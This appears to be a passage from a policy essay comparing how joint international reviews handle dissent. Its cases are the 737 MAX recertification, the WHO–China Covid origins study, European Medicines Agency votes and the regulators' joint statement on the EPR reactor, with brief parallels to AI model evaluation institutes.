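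The team worked from about May to September and met three times, for a total of four weeks. FAA and Boeing staff briefed its members, who also spent two weeks reviewing certification records held by Boeing. Most of them had far better access than they had had before approving the aircraft, but the team complained that restrictions on information from the accident investigations had reduced its capacity and efficiency. It also lacked the expertise to judge maintenance training, and the FAA had ruled out any role for it in deciding when the MAX could fly again.

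The members found that the documents Boeing submitted never assessed MCAS as a complete function. They also found that the FAA knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate, and that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists. They saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who did certification work for the FAA.

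| Subject | What members recommended to the FAA |
|---|---|
| 1. New versions of old designs | Judge each change by its effect on the whole aircraft |
| 2. Rules and guidance | Update those that are out of date |
| 3. Consistency | Recheck the MAX against three specific rules |
| 4. Changes during certification | Get involved early and keep track of every change and assumption |
| 5. Delegation | Employ enough experienced engineers, and protect Boeing's delegated staff from pressure |
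| 6. Whole-aircraft safety | Test how functions fail as well as how they work |
| 7. Human factors | Hire more specialists in how people use complex systems |
| 8. Development errors | Make manufacturers follow the best current practice for catching them |
| 9. Operations | Bring airline experience into certification |
| 10. Pilot training | Document how it decides what goes in manuals, and review training for a badly trimmed aircraft |
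| 11. Maintenance | Study whether training requirements are adequate |
| 12. After an accident | Review how it judges risk, and share as much safety information as possible |

In principle, a single regulator could make a recommendation that the FAA's own members opposed, because the FAA had invited recommendations "whether or not they represented a consensus". Hart called the result a compilation in his covering letter, and the team avoided calling it a report.

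The document presents its observations and findings in the name of the whole team. Unlike some joint bodies, it does not name the member behind any recommendation or record objections. Members gained freedom to criticise, but readers can't tell, for instance, whether Canada wanted stronger wording or the FAA's members resisted a finding.

The regulators' report went to Bahrami, whose department had let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the report a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators. The foreign members joined in its harsh criticism even though the FAA had commissioned the report and most of their agencies still relied on American approvals. But they did so after 346 people had died, when further silence would have damaged their own reputations.

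### A Canadian engineer's objection

Five weeks later, a more radical disagreement became public by accident. On 19 November 2019, Jim Marko, who managed aircraft integration and safety assessment at Transport Canada, emailed colleagues at the FAA, EASA and ANAC. The Air Current reported that he was "troubled by the continuance of open issues" in Boeing's revised software. He saw removing MCAS as the only way forward.

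Marko thought that removing MCAS would create certification problems, but that regulators could manage them, according to AVweb's *Canadian Official Suggests MCAS Be Scrapped On MAX*. About two weeks earlier, an international panel had judged Boeing's changes safe. Marko also worried about how the regulators would decide, and wrote in a passage quoted by iNFOnews that he felt "final decisions on acceptance will not be technically based".

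The New York Times soon obtained the email. Transport Canada confirmed that it was genuine but distanced itself from the contents. *Canadian official's critique of 737 MAX software reflects 'working-level' view* (Lampert and Shepardson, 2019) reported that the agency called the email part of "working-level discussions" that it had not reviewed. Without the leak, the public would probably not have known that a senior Canadian specialist had doubted the whole approach.

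The regulators kept MCAS in a redesigned form. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can't overpower the pilots' controls. These changes dealt with the faults behind the two crashes, so Canada's later approval doesn't prove that it overruled Marko for political reasons. Transport Canada has not published a full reply to Marko's argument.

Marko emailed his objection directly to the Americans, whereas Canada had kept its intelligence papers on Iraq from Washington to avoid a quarrel. Engineers at the four agencies apparently saw blunt private criticism as a normal part of their work.

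### Different conditions for flying again

EASA announced in September 2019 that it would insist on its own tests, according to City A.M.'s *Boeing 737 Max*. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists the four conditions EASA set: investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes, EASA had to finish an independent review of the design, and pilots had to receive adequate training.

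The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, after requiring new software, rerouted wiring, a test flight for each aircraft and simulator training for pilots. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, followed a week later. ANAC (2020) described its review as long and independent, but it agreed with the FAA on all the necessary points and adopted the FAA's order. Three years earlier, ANAC had imposed a training condition of its own, so its agreement in 2020 doesn't show that it habitually defers to the FAA.

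EASA let European airlines resume 737 MAX flights on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA cleared the aircraft. EASA's order, *AD 2021-0039* (2021), records that EASA did not adopt the FAA's version. But European aircraft did not need different MCAS software from American ones, and Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) reports that the physical changes were also the same.

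One of the two main differences concerned the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor can set it off when there is no stall and distract the pilots while they deal with other alarms. EASA allowed pilots to cut its power in that case and required coloured caps on the circuit breakers so that pilots could find them quickly. It also temporarily banned certain high-precision landings.

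Canada ran its own flight tests in August 2020. Robinson told MPs that November that Canadian airlines would have to follow extra flight-deck procedures and different training. He added that this did not mean the FAA had a lower safety standard. The next month Transport Canada announced that it, too, would let pilots silence a false stick shaker. It lifted its ban in January 2021.

These differences were small, and critics could say the two regulators wanted to show independence without seriously delaying the aircraft. But EASA also obtained a promise from Boeing to improve the MAX further, including by adding another source of angle-of-attack data. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX fleet with an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall warnings, both of which foreign regulators had demanded and the FAA had not required.

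### Comments attached to an accident report

In the dispute over the second crash, it was the United States that wanted its disagreement recorded. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. Other countries take part if, for example, they designed or built the aircraft. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the lead country must send them its draft report, and they normally have 60 days to comment. The lead country must then either change the report to reflect their comments or, if they ask, attach the comments to the final version.

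Ethiopia published its final report on the Flight 302 crash in December 2022. The report attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after false sensor data, and listed ten contributing factors. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, all ten concerned MCAS or Boeing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS had played a central part. But it thought Ethiopia had neglected the crew's actions, and argued that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The French investigation agency, the BEA, also thought the report did not adequately cover how the crew had flown.

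Ethiopia did not attach the latest comments from the NTSB and the French agency, only links to those they had made on a first draft almost two years earlier. The NTSB published its comments on its website on 27 December, and the French agency soon did the same. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also complained that the final version contained material the board had not had a chance to review, which she called "unprecedented", according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

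In January the NTSB published further comments. Ethiopia had blamed an electrical fault for the false sensor readings, but the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. It also noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

Each side had reason to favor its own account of the crash. Ethiopia's investigators belonged to its transport ministry, and the airline was state-owned. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and Boeing, but it was commenting on a crash that had embarrassed both. France's agreement with the NTSB strengthens the American case because France, the home of Airbus, had little reason to protect Boeing, although a French company had helped make the engines.

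The rule giving the NTSB and the BEA the right to attach comments did not force Ethiopia to publish their disagreement, and international aviation bodies have few ways to punish a state that ignores the rule. But because the right was recognised, the two agencies could publish their comments separately without seeming to break the confidentiality of the investigation. Readers could then see what Ethiopia had left out and compare the rival accounts.

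### Deference, missing information and the power to ground aircraft

Foreign regulators were silent before the first crash mostly because they lacked information and so had not found the danger. Boeing had not disclosed its worst simulator result, and the FAA did not fully understand MCAS. Robinson told MPs that, according to the congressional investigation, validating regulators had lacked the full information they needed.

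Foreign regulators trusted the FAA and deferred to it, so they did not look harder at the 737 MAX. Such trust can discourage questions as effectively as a threat. EASA accepted an assurance about training, and Canada approved the aircraft before getting an answer about stalls. Both decisions made sense in a system that had made flying extremely safe, and neither is evidence that the regulators feared American punishment.

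Foreign regulators could not plead ignorance as easily after November 2018, because they knew by then that MCAS existed and that a bad sensor could set it off. Yet none grounded the MAX at that point. Most relied on the FAA's judgement that instructions to pilots would be enough until Boeing corrected the software. They may not have known that the FAA expected more crashes without that correction.

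Foreign regulators' legal powers had not changed when they stopped deferring to the FAA in March 2019, so the power to ground an aircraft was not enough to produce dissent. It did make dissent effective once they were willing. China and EASA could act without the FAA's data or consent, and Boeing couldn't respond by withdrawing access, because it needed their approval to sell and deliver aircraft. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said his staff "asked difficult questions until we got answers", according to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*. An AI institute that tests models only by invitation can ask equally difficult questions, but a company that doesn't want to answer can still release its model.

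## Three ways joint reviews handle disagreement

The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX could publish a recommendation that some of its members opposed. Some other joint reviews publish only what every side accepts, including the government whose territory they are studying. Others decide by majority and print the minority's reasons beside the main conclusion, a practice called recorded dissent. Regulators can also reach their own conclusions separately and sign a joint statement only where they agree.

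### Who ran the coronavirus study

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the animal source of the virus that causes Covid-19. WHO can't send investigators into a country without an invitation, so it had to negotiate terms with China, which controlled the sites and the records. The Wall Street Journal's *How The WHO’s Hunt For Covid’s Origins Stumbled In China* reports that the terms gave China a veto over who joined the international team. The terms did not mention a possible laboratory accident or call for full laboratory inspections.

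WHO chose ten outside experts from about 40 candidates and sent China the list in September. China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. WHO says China played no part in the selection and rejected nobody. The United States had suggested three government scientists, but American officials said WHO contacted none of them. Seven people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten experts, giving the international side 17 members, the same number as the Chinese side.

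Chinese researchers carried out the studies, and the international members reviewed the results and asked for further analysis. The joint report (WHO, 2021), published in March 2021, presents the methods and results as the Chinese researchers described them. The international members spent 28 days in Wuhan, but for the first 14 they were in quarantine and met their counterparts only by video.

Staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 for early cases of Covid-19. They picked out 92 patients, and later tests and reviews ruled out all of them. The international members thought 92 was far too few, and asked why China had not tested for antibodies until weeks before they arrived, when any antibodies might have faded. They requested the raw, anonymised records so they could apply their own criteria, which they thought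 might yield closer to 1,000 possible cases. Members told The Wall Street Journal that the Chinese side refused.

Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food safety specialist who led the international team, gave a more sympathetic explanation. In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), he said that many countries' privacy laws restrict sharing patients' details with outsiders, and that the records were hard to assemble because thousands of medical staff had produced them. Whatever the reason, the international members were in much the same position as an AI institute that marks a model's answers but can't run the model.

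### A show of hands in Wuhan

The team considered four ways the virus might have reached people: directly from its original animal host, through another animal, on food (particularly frozen food), or through an accidental infection in a laboratory. On 3 February 2021 the international members spent about three hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses. They heard presentations on its research, safety procedures and staff health, and questioned its scientists. Several members later said they had not seen the original safety, personnel or experiment logs. A month after the visit, the Washington Examiner's *WHO team leader admits no ‘hard facts or detailed data’* (2021) quoted Ben Embarek as saying the team had not received detailed data on the institute's work.

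The two sides met in a hotel conference room on 8 February to rate each possibility. They used a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely", which their report calls arbitrary. After hearing arguments for and against, they voted by show of hands and unanimously gave a laboratory incident the lowest rating. Peter Daszak, an American member whose organisation had funded research at the Wuhan institute, said he voted last because of that connection.

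The report bases the rating on the findings that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019, that the Wuhan laboratories were well managed, and that their staff had shown no sign of infection. In favour of an incident, it notes that laboratory accidents happen and that another Wuhan laboratory moved to a site near the city's Huanan market on 2 December 2019. Much of the evidence against an incident came from the laboratories themselves.

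Under the study's rules, members served as individual scientists and their opinions carried equal weight. But everyone in the room could see how the others voted, and many of the Chinese participants reported to a government that had already ruled out a laboratory accident. International members said that foreign ministry officials had attended meetings, although the ministry denied that any of its officials belonged to the expert group.

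A unanimous vote in such conditions is weak evidence that everyone privately agreed. Suppose a group would vote unanimously 90% of the time if all its members agreed, and 80% of the time if a third of them had doubts. A unanimous vote would then raise the odds of real agreement by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to one whenever members have strong reasons to hide their doubts.

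### The bargain over the wording

In August 2021 the Danish broadcaster TV2 showed a documentary in which Ben Embarek described the negotiations. The Washington Examiner's *WHO leader says Chinese pressure shaped conclusions on lab leak* quotes him as saying that 48 hours before the mission ended, the two sides still had not agreed to mention laboratories at all. His Chinese counterparts thought mentioning them was impossible and not worth discussing. He told them that nobody would find a report credible if it left laboratories out.

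They gave way on condition that the report did not recommend any specific studies of the laboratory hypothesis. When the interviewer asked whether China had required the words "extremely unlikely", Ben Embarek replied that this was "the category we chose to put it in at the end, yes". He said he considered a laboratory incident "unlikely", one step more likely on the team's scale. The published report is consistent with his account: it proposes follow-up studies for the other three hypotheses but not for the laboratory hypothesis.

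WHO and Ben Embarek gave confusing responses to the documentary. He told The Washington Post that an article about it contained a wrong translation, and WHO's spokesman at first agreed. The spokesman later told the Washington Examiner that the original Danish article had quoted Ben Embarek accurately. In March, Ben Embarek had told reporters that he felt political pressure, including from outside China, but that nobody had pressed him to remove anything from the report (The Business Standard, *WHO mission leader says felt 'political pressure,' but not to alter report*). That is compatible with his later account, in which the Chinese side resisted an addition.

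Ben Embarek thought the bargain had been worthwhile. He called the four-page account of the visit to the Wuhan institute "golden pages" because the Chinese side had not discussed the subject anywhere else.

### Objections from WHO and 14 governments

The study's sponsor was among the first to question its conclusion. On 11 February, two days after the team announced its ratings, Tedros told member states that all hypotheses remained open. When the report came out on 30 March, he said he did not believe the assessment of a laboratory incident "was extensive enough" (UN News, 2021). He also said the team had struggled to get raw data, and he offered to send more missions with specialists.

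The experts faced pressure from this side too. *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, quotes an email in which Daszak accused Tedros of using a video call on 15 February to try to get the team to change its rating. WHO's spokesman denied this, saying that Tedros had told the scientists their position was unsubstantiated but had not asked them to alter it.

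Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, issued a statement on the day of publication. In the UK government's *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*, they complained that the study had started late and "lacked access to complete, original data and samples". They criticised the conditions the experts had worked under but did not offer a rival conclusion. China accused its critics of "politicizing the issue", according to DW's *COVID* (2021).

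Some governments had more to lose than others by speaking up. Australia signed the statement even though China had restricted imports of Australian wine after Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020. Australian officials saw the restrictions as retribution. Germany did not sign the statement in March. Western officials had told The Wall Street Journal that Germany was reluctant to criticise the selection of the team because it feared antagonising an important trading partner. The same fear may explain why it did not sign, but Germany could have had other reasons.

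### What the next expert group could not find out

In 2021 Tedros set up a new 27-member body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, which was more open about its disagreements. Its preliminary report of June 2022 recommended further investigation of a possible laboratory incident, and a footnote named three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, who objected. They argued that no new scientific evidence cast doubt on the conclusion of the 2021 study.

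The group published its full report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), on 27 June 2025. MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) quotes the report's finding that "much of the information needed to evaluate fully all hypotheses has not been provided". WHO was still asking China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the 27 members wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that nobody could be certain without more data.

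One member resigned that week and three others asked WHO to remove their names from the report, according to Global News. Tedros said some disagreement was to be expected. Readers can tell from a missing name that a member did not want to endorse the text, but not which part the member objected to or why. The 2022 footnote was more useful because readers could compare the three members' argument with the majority's.

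### Signed dissent at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency requires this kind of disclosure. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use advises the European Commission on whether companies may sell a medicine across the EU. The agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) gives each of the 27 member states one member, so Malta has the same vote as Germany. The committee can add up to five specialists, for a maximum of 32 voting members.

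For each medicine, the committee appoints one member as rapporteur to lead the scientific evaluation. For a new medicine, a second member criticises the rapporteur's report or writes a separate one. The committee then tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't. Members may abstain only if they have a conflict of interest.

A favourable opinion needs an absolute majority, which is more than half of everyone entitled to vote, or 17 of the 32 voting members. At least two thirds of the members, or 22, must take part, directly or through another member. If only 22 do, a vote of 16 to 6 in favour still fails, and the committee's opinion is negative.

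Committee members who disagree with an opinion on a medicine must state their reasons in writing. The committee names them in the opinion, attaches their reasons and publishes those reasons with the other documents on the medicine. This gives dissenters a firmer right than states have to attach comments to an accident report, because the majority can't leave the reasons out.

Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but take part in the agency's work. Their committee members can't vote, but the committee must state their positions separately and attach them if they disagree with the majority. This lets a junior partner put its objection on record even though it has no power over the decision.

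In an older case, a vote revealed how closely the committee was divided over Glybera, a gene therapy for a very rare inherited disorder in which fat builds up in the blood and can cause dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. The committee rejected the therapy in 2011. The European Commission then asked the members to reconsider it for only the most severely affected patients, and in April 2012 they voted 16 to 15 in favour. That was one vote short of the 17 they needed, so their official opinion was again negative.

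Both sides had reasonable arguments. Only 27 patients had received Glybera in the main studies, and the fall in their blood fats did not last. But they seemed to have fewer attacks of pancreatitis, and they had no alternative treatment. In July 2012 enough members supported approval for the restricted group. The word "negative" alone, in April, had not shown that more members favoured the medicine than opposed it.

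Later cases show that the committee can change its mind. In July 2024 it recommended against lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, because it thought the modest slowing of decline did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, which must go to a new rapporteur. In November the committee recommended the drug for a narrower group, excluding patients with two copies of a gene that raises that risk.

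The agency's annual reports show that the committee adopts most of its opinions by consensus. This could mean that the evidence is usually clear, or that members settle their differences before a vote. Members who join the consensus also avoid the work of writing a public dissent.

Small states have equal votes but fewer means to disagree. A few national agencies, including those of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, have traditionally led a large share of the assessments. A member from a small agency often has to rely on a colleague's analysis and may lack the staff to challenge it. Because the committee names dissenters, researchers can count how often each country objects, which they can't do for the WHO–China study. But a low count would need careful interpretation, since a small country might have agreed, lacked the staff to object, or not wanted to offend a larger agency.

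### Finland's objection to a French reactor

In the third case, regulators in Finland, France and Britain were each assessing the EPR, a large nuclear reactor from the French company Areva. They did not have to agree, and no committee voted. Finland had begun building one at Olkiluoto in 2005, and France started another at Flamanville in 2007. The French electricity company EDF wanted to build more in Britain. The French state controlled both Areva and EDF.

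A reactor has control systems that run it in normal conditions and safety systems that take over if something goes wrong. In the EPR, both relied heavily on computers that exchanged information. The regulators worried that one fault could disable both, and said in a passage quoted by Energy Daily that "they should not fail together".

Some invented figures show why independence matters so much. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once every 10 years, and the safety system fails to respond once in every 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of control failures also disable the safety system. The rate becomes

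0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.001 per year,

or about once in 1,000 years. A small shared weakness has made the double failure 100 times more likely, although each system is as reliable as before.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, complained first. In December 2008 its head, Jukka Laaksonen, wrote to Areva's chief executive that he saw no real progress on the design of these systems. He warned that the reactor could not start up without a design that met Finnish safety principles. The letter became public the following spring.

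Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) formalized its own objection in April 2009 in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*. It had four main concerns, including how closely the systems were connected. HSE continued reviewing the reactor, and one of its assessments found no reason in the control systems to keep the design from moving to the next stage, a more detailed engineering examination.

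STUK raised its concerns again on 2 July. France's regulator, ASN, would not comment at the time because it was still assessing the systems, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International. On 2 November the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They said the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Focus on EPR's systems*, 2009).

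### Why France joined and what Areva changed

ASN had its own technical grounds for signing. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency traces the joint statement to a meeting of ASN's advisory committee on the reactor's control systems. ASN also wrote to EDF criticising the complexity of the design. A 2006 law had made ASN independent of ministers, so it did not need the government's approval to criticise two state-controlled companies.

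Finland and Britain had already objected in public, which probably also mattered. If they had forced Areva to change the reactor while France accepted the original design, ASN would have had to explain why French residents needed less protection. Signing with two foreign regulators also made it harder to dismiss the criticism as a Finnish quarrel with a late contractor or as British hostility to French industry. ASN has not given these as its reasons, but they fit its change from silence in July to public criticism in November.

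The regulators asked the companies to improve the design but did not dictate how. They expected similar, though not necessarily identical, solutions in each country. EDF soon suggested a hard-wired backup, which uses fixed electrical circuits instead of software. Stop Hinkley, a British campaign group, noted that the early proposal had no detail.

The British version eventually included a separate safety system that did not use computers. Its designers also made important data links one-way, so that a fault in a less important system could not spread to a more important one. HSE was satisfied and closed its formal issue, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. Finland also required a hard-wired backup.

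STUK did not approve the overall design of Olkiluoto's control systems until 2014, and the reactor began regular production in 2023, 14 years behind the original schedule. The regulators' insistence on independent systems accounts for only part of that delay, much of which came from poor planning and construction problems.

Finland was the smallest of the three countries and depended on a French supplier, Areva, for its new reactor. But Finland's regulator, STUK, could refuse to let the reactor operate, so Areva needed its consent to finish the project. This legal power explains Finland's willingness to object better than the joint statement does, since STUK's head, Laaksonen, had complained 11 months before the other two regulators joined him.

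### What each rule protects

| | WHO–China study | European Medicines Agency | Nuclear regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a joint conclusion | Agreement between the Chinese and international teams | Consensus or an absolute majority | Agreement among the three on a short text |
| Option for someone who disagreed | Bargain over the wording or hold up the report | Publish signed reasons | Stay out and publish alone |
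| Main source of evidence | Studies by the host country | The company's application | Documents each regulator could demand from the companies |
| Hidden from readers | Compromises between the two sides | Compromises made before a vote | Points on which the regulators differed |

Agreement with the host protects access. Without it, the international team would not have entered Wuhan, and the public might not have seen the results of more than 900 swabs from the Huanan market, which Daszak said nobody had published before. But the agreement also let China bargain over the conclusions, not just the evidence. A host could in principle control access to its records and let visiting reviewers write their own conclusions, but it would then have less reason to invite reviewers.

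If he had been able to record a dissent, Ben Embarek could have rated a laboratory incident "unlikely" and explained what the team had not been allowed to see, but he still would not have got the raw data. Withholding evidence from the medicines committee is risky for a company because it needs the committee's opinion to sell a new drug throughout the EU. WHO had nothing similar to offer or refuse China.

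Separate regulators keep the most freedom because none needs the others' permission to publish. Their joint statement was forceful because three bodies with different national interests had reached the same conclusion through their own assessments. But no regulator has to speak, and ASN stayed silent for months. A joint text also tends to include only what all its signatories accept, and the November statement did not set out all four of Britain's concerns.

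AI institutes have used at least two of these approaches. The British and American reports on Claude and o1 resemble the work of separate regulators, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 is written in a single voice. The Network's guide for evaluators does not recommend either approach.

### The case against public dissent

Ben Embarek thought publishing disagreements could make expert advice less useful. He told reporters in March 2021 that consensus made his team's report much stronger than one with "two or three different sets of views". He added that the team would have published the differing views if it had not reached agreement.

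Some research supports this argument. "A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication" (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that audiences often reacted badly to disagreement among scientists, but that uncertainty expressed as error ranges or probabilities usually did no harm and sometimes increased trust. Agencies might therefore do better to explain how strong the evidence is than to have experts argue in public.

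But most such experiments measure people's immediate reactions to a message, not their reactions when they later learn that a united front concealed a negotiation. The WHO–China report lost much of its authority on the day it appeared, when Tedros and 14 governments questioned it. Recording dissent might have weakened the headline finding, but it would also have given critics less to expose.

A more serious objection is that publishing names can politicise the experts. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in "The Judicial Trilemma", argue that an international court can't fully combine judicial independence, published individual votes and renewable terms. If a government can see how its judge voted and then decide whether to renew the appointment, the judge has a reason to please it. The EU's Court of Justice has renewable terms but keeps votes secret. The European Court of Human Rights publishes dissents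 and limits judges to a single nine-year term.

The medicines committee publishes its members' dissents, and members serve three-year terms that their governments can renew. Under its rules, governments are not to give members instructions that conflict with their duties. But a government that dislikes a member's dissents can choose someone else when the term ends. This danger is probably small for most medicines, because few governments have a stake in them, and greater when the manufacturer is based in the member's own country.

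Experts may also use a public dissent to defend their government's position. In the 2022 footnote on the coronavirus, the Chinese member opposed further work on a laboratory incident, as Beijing did. Readers could reasonably wonder whether this judgement was scientific or political. Under a consensus rule, the member would still have had influence, because the same objection could have shaped the main text, as it had in Wuhan, without readers being told who had made it.
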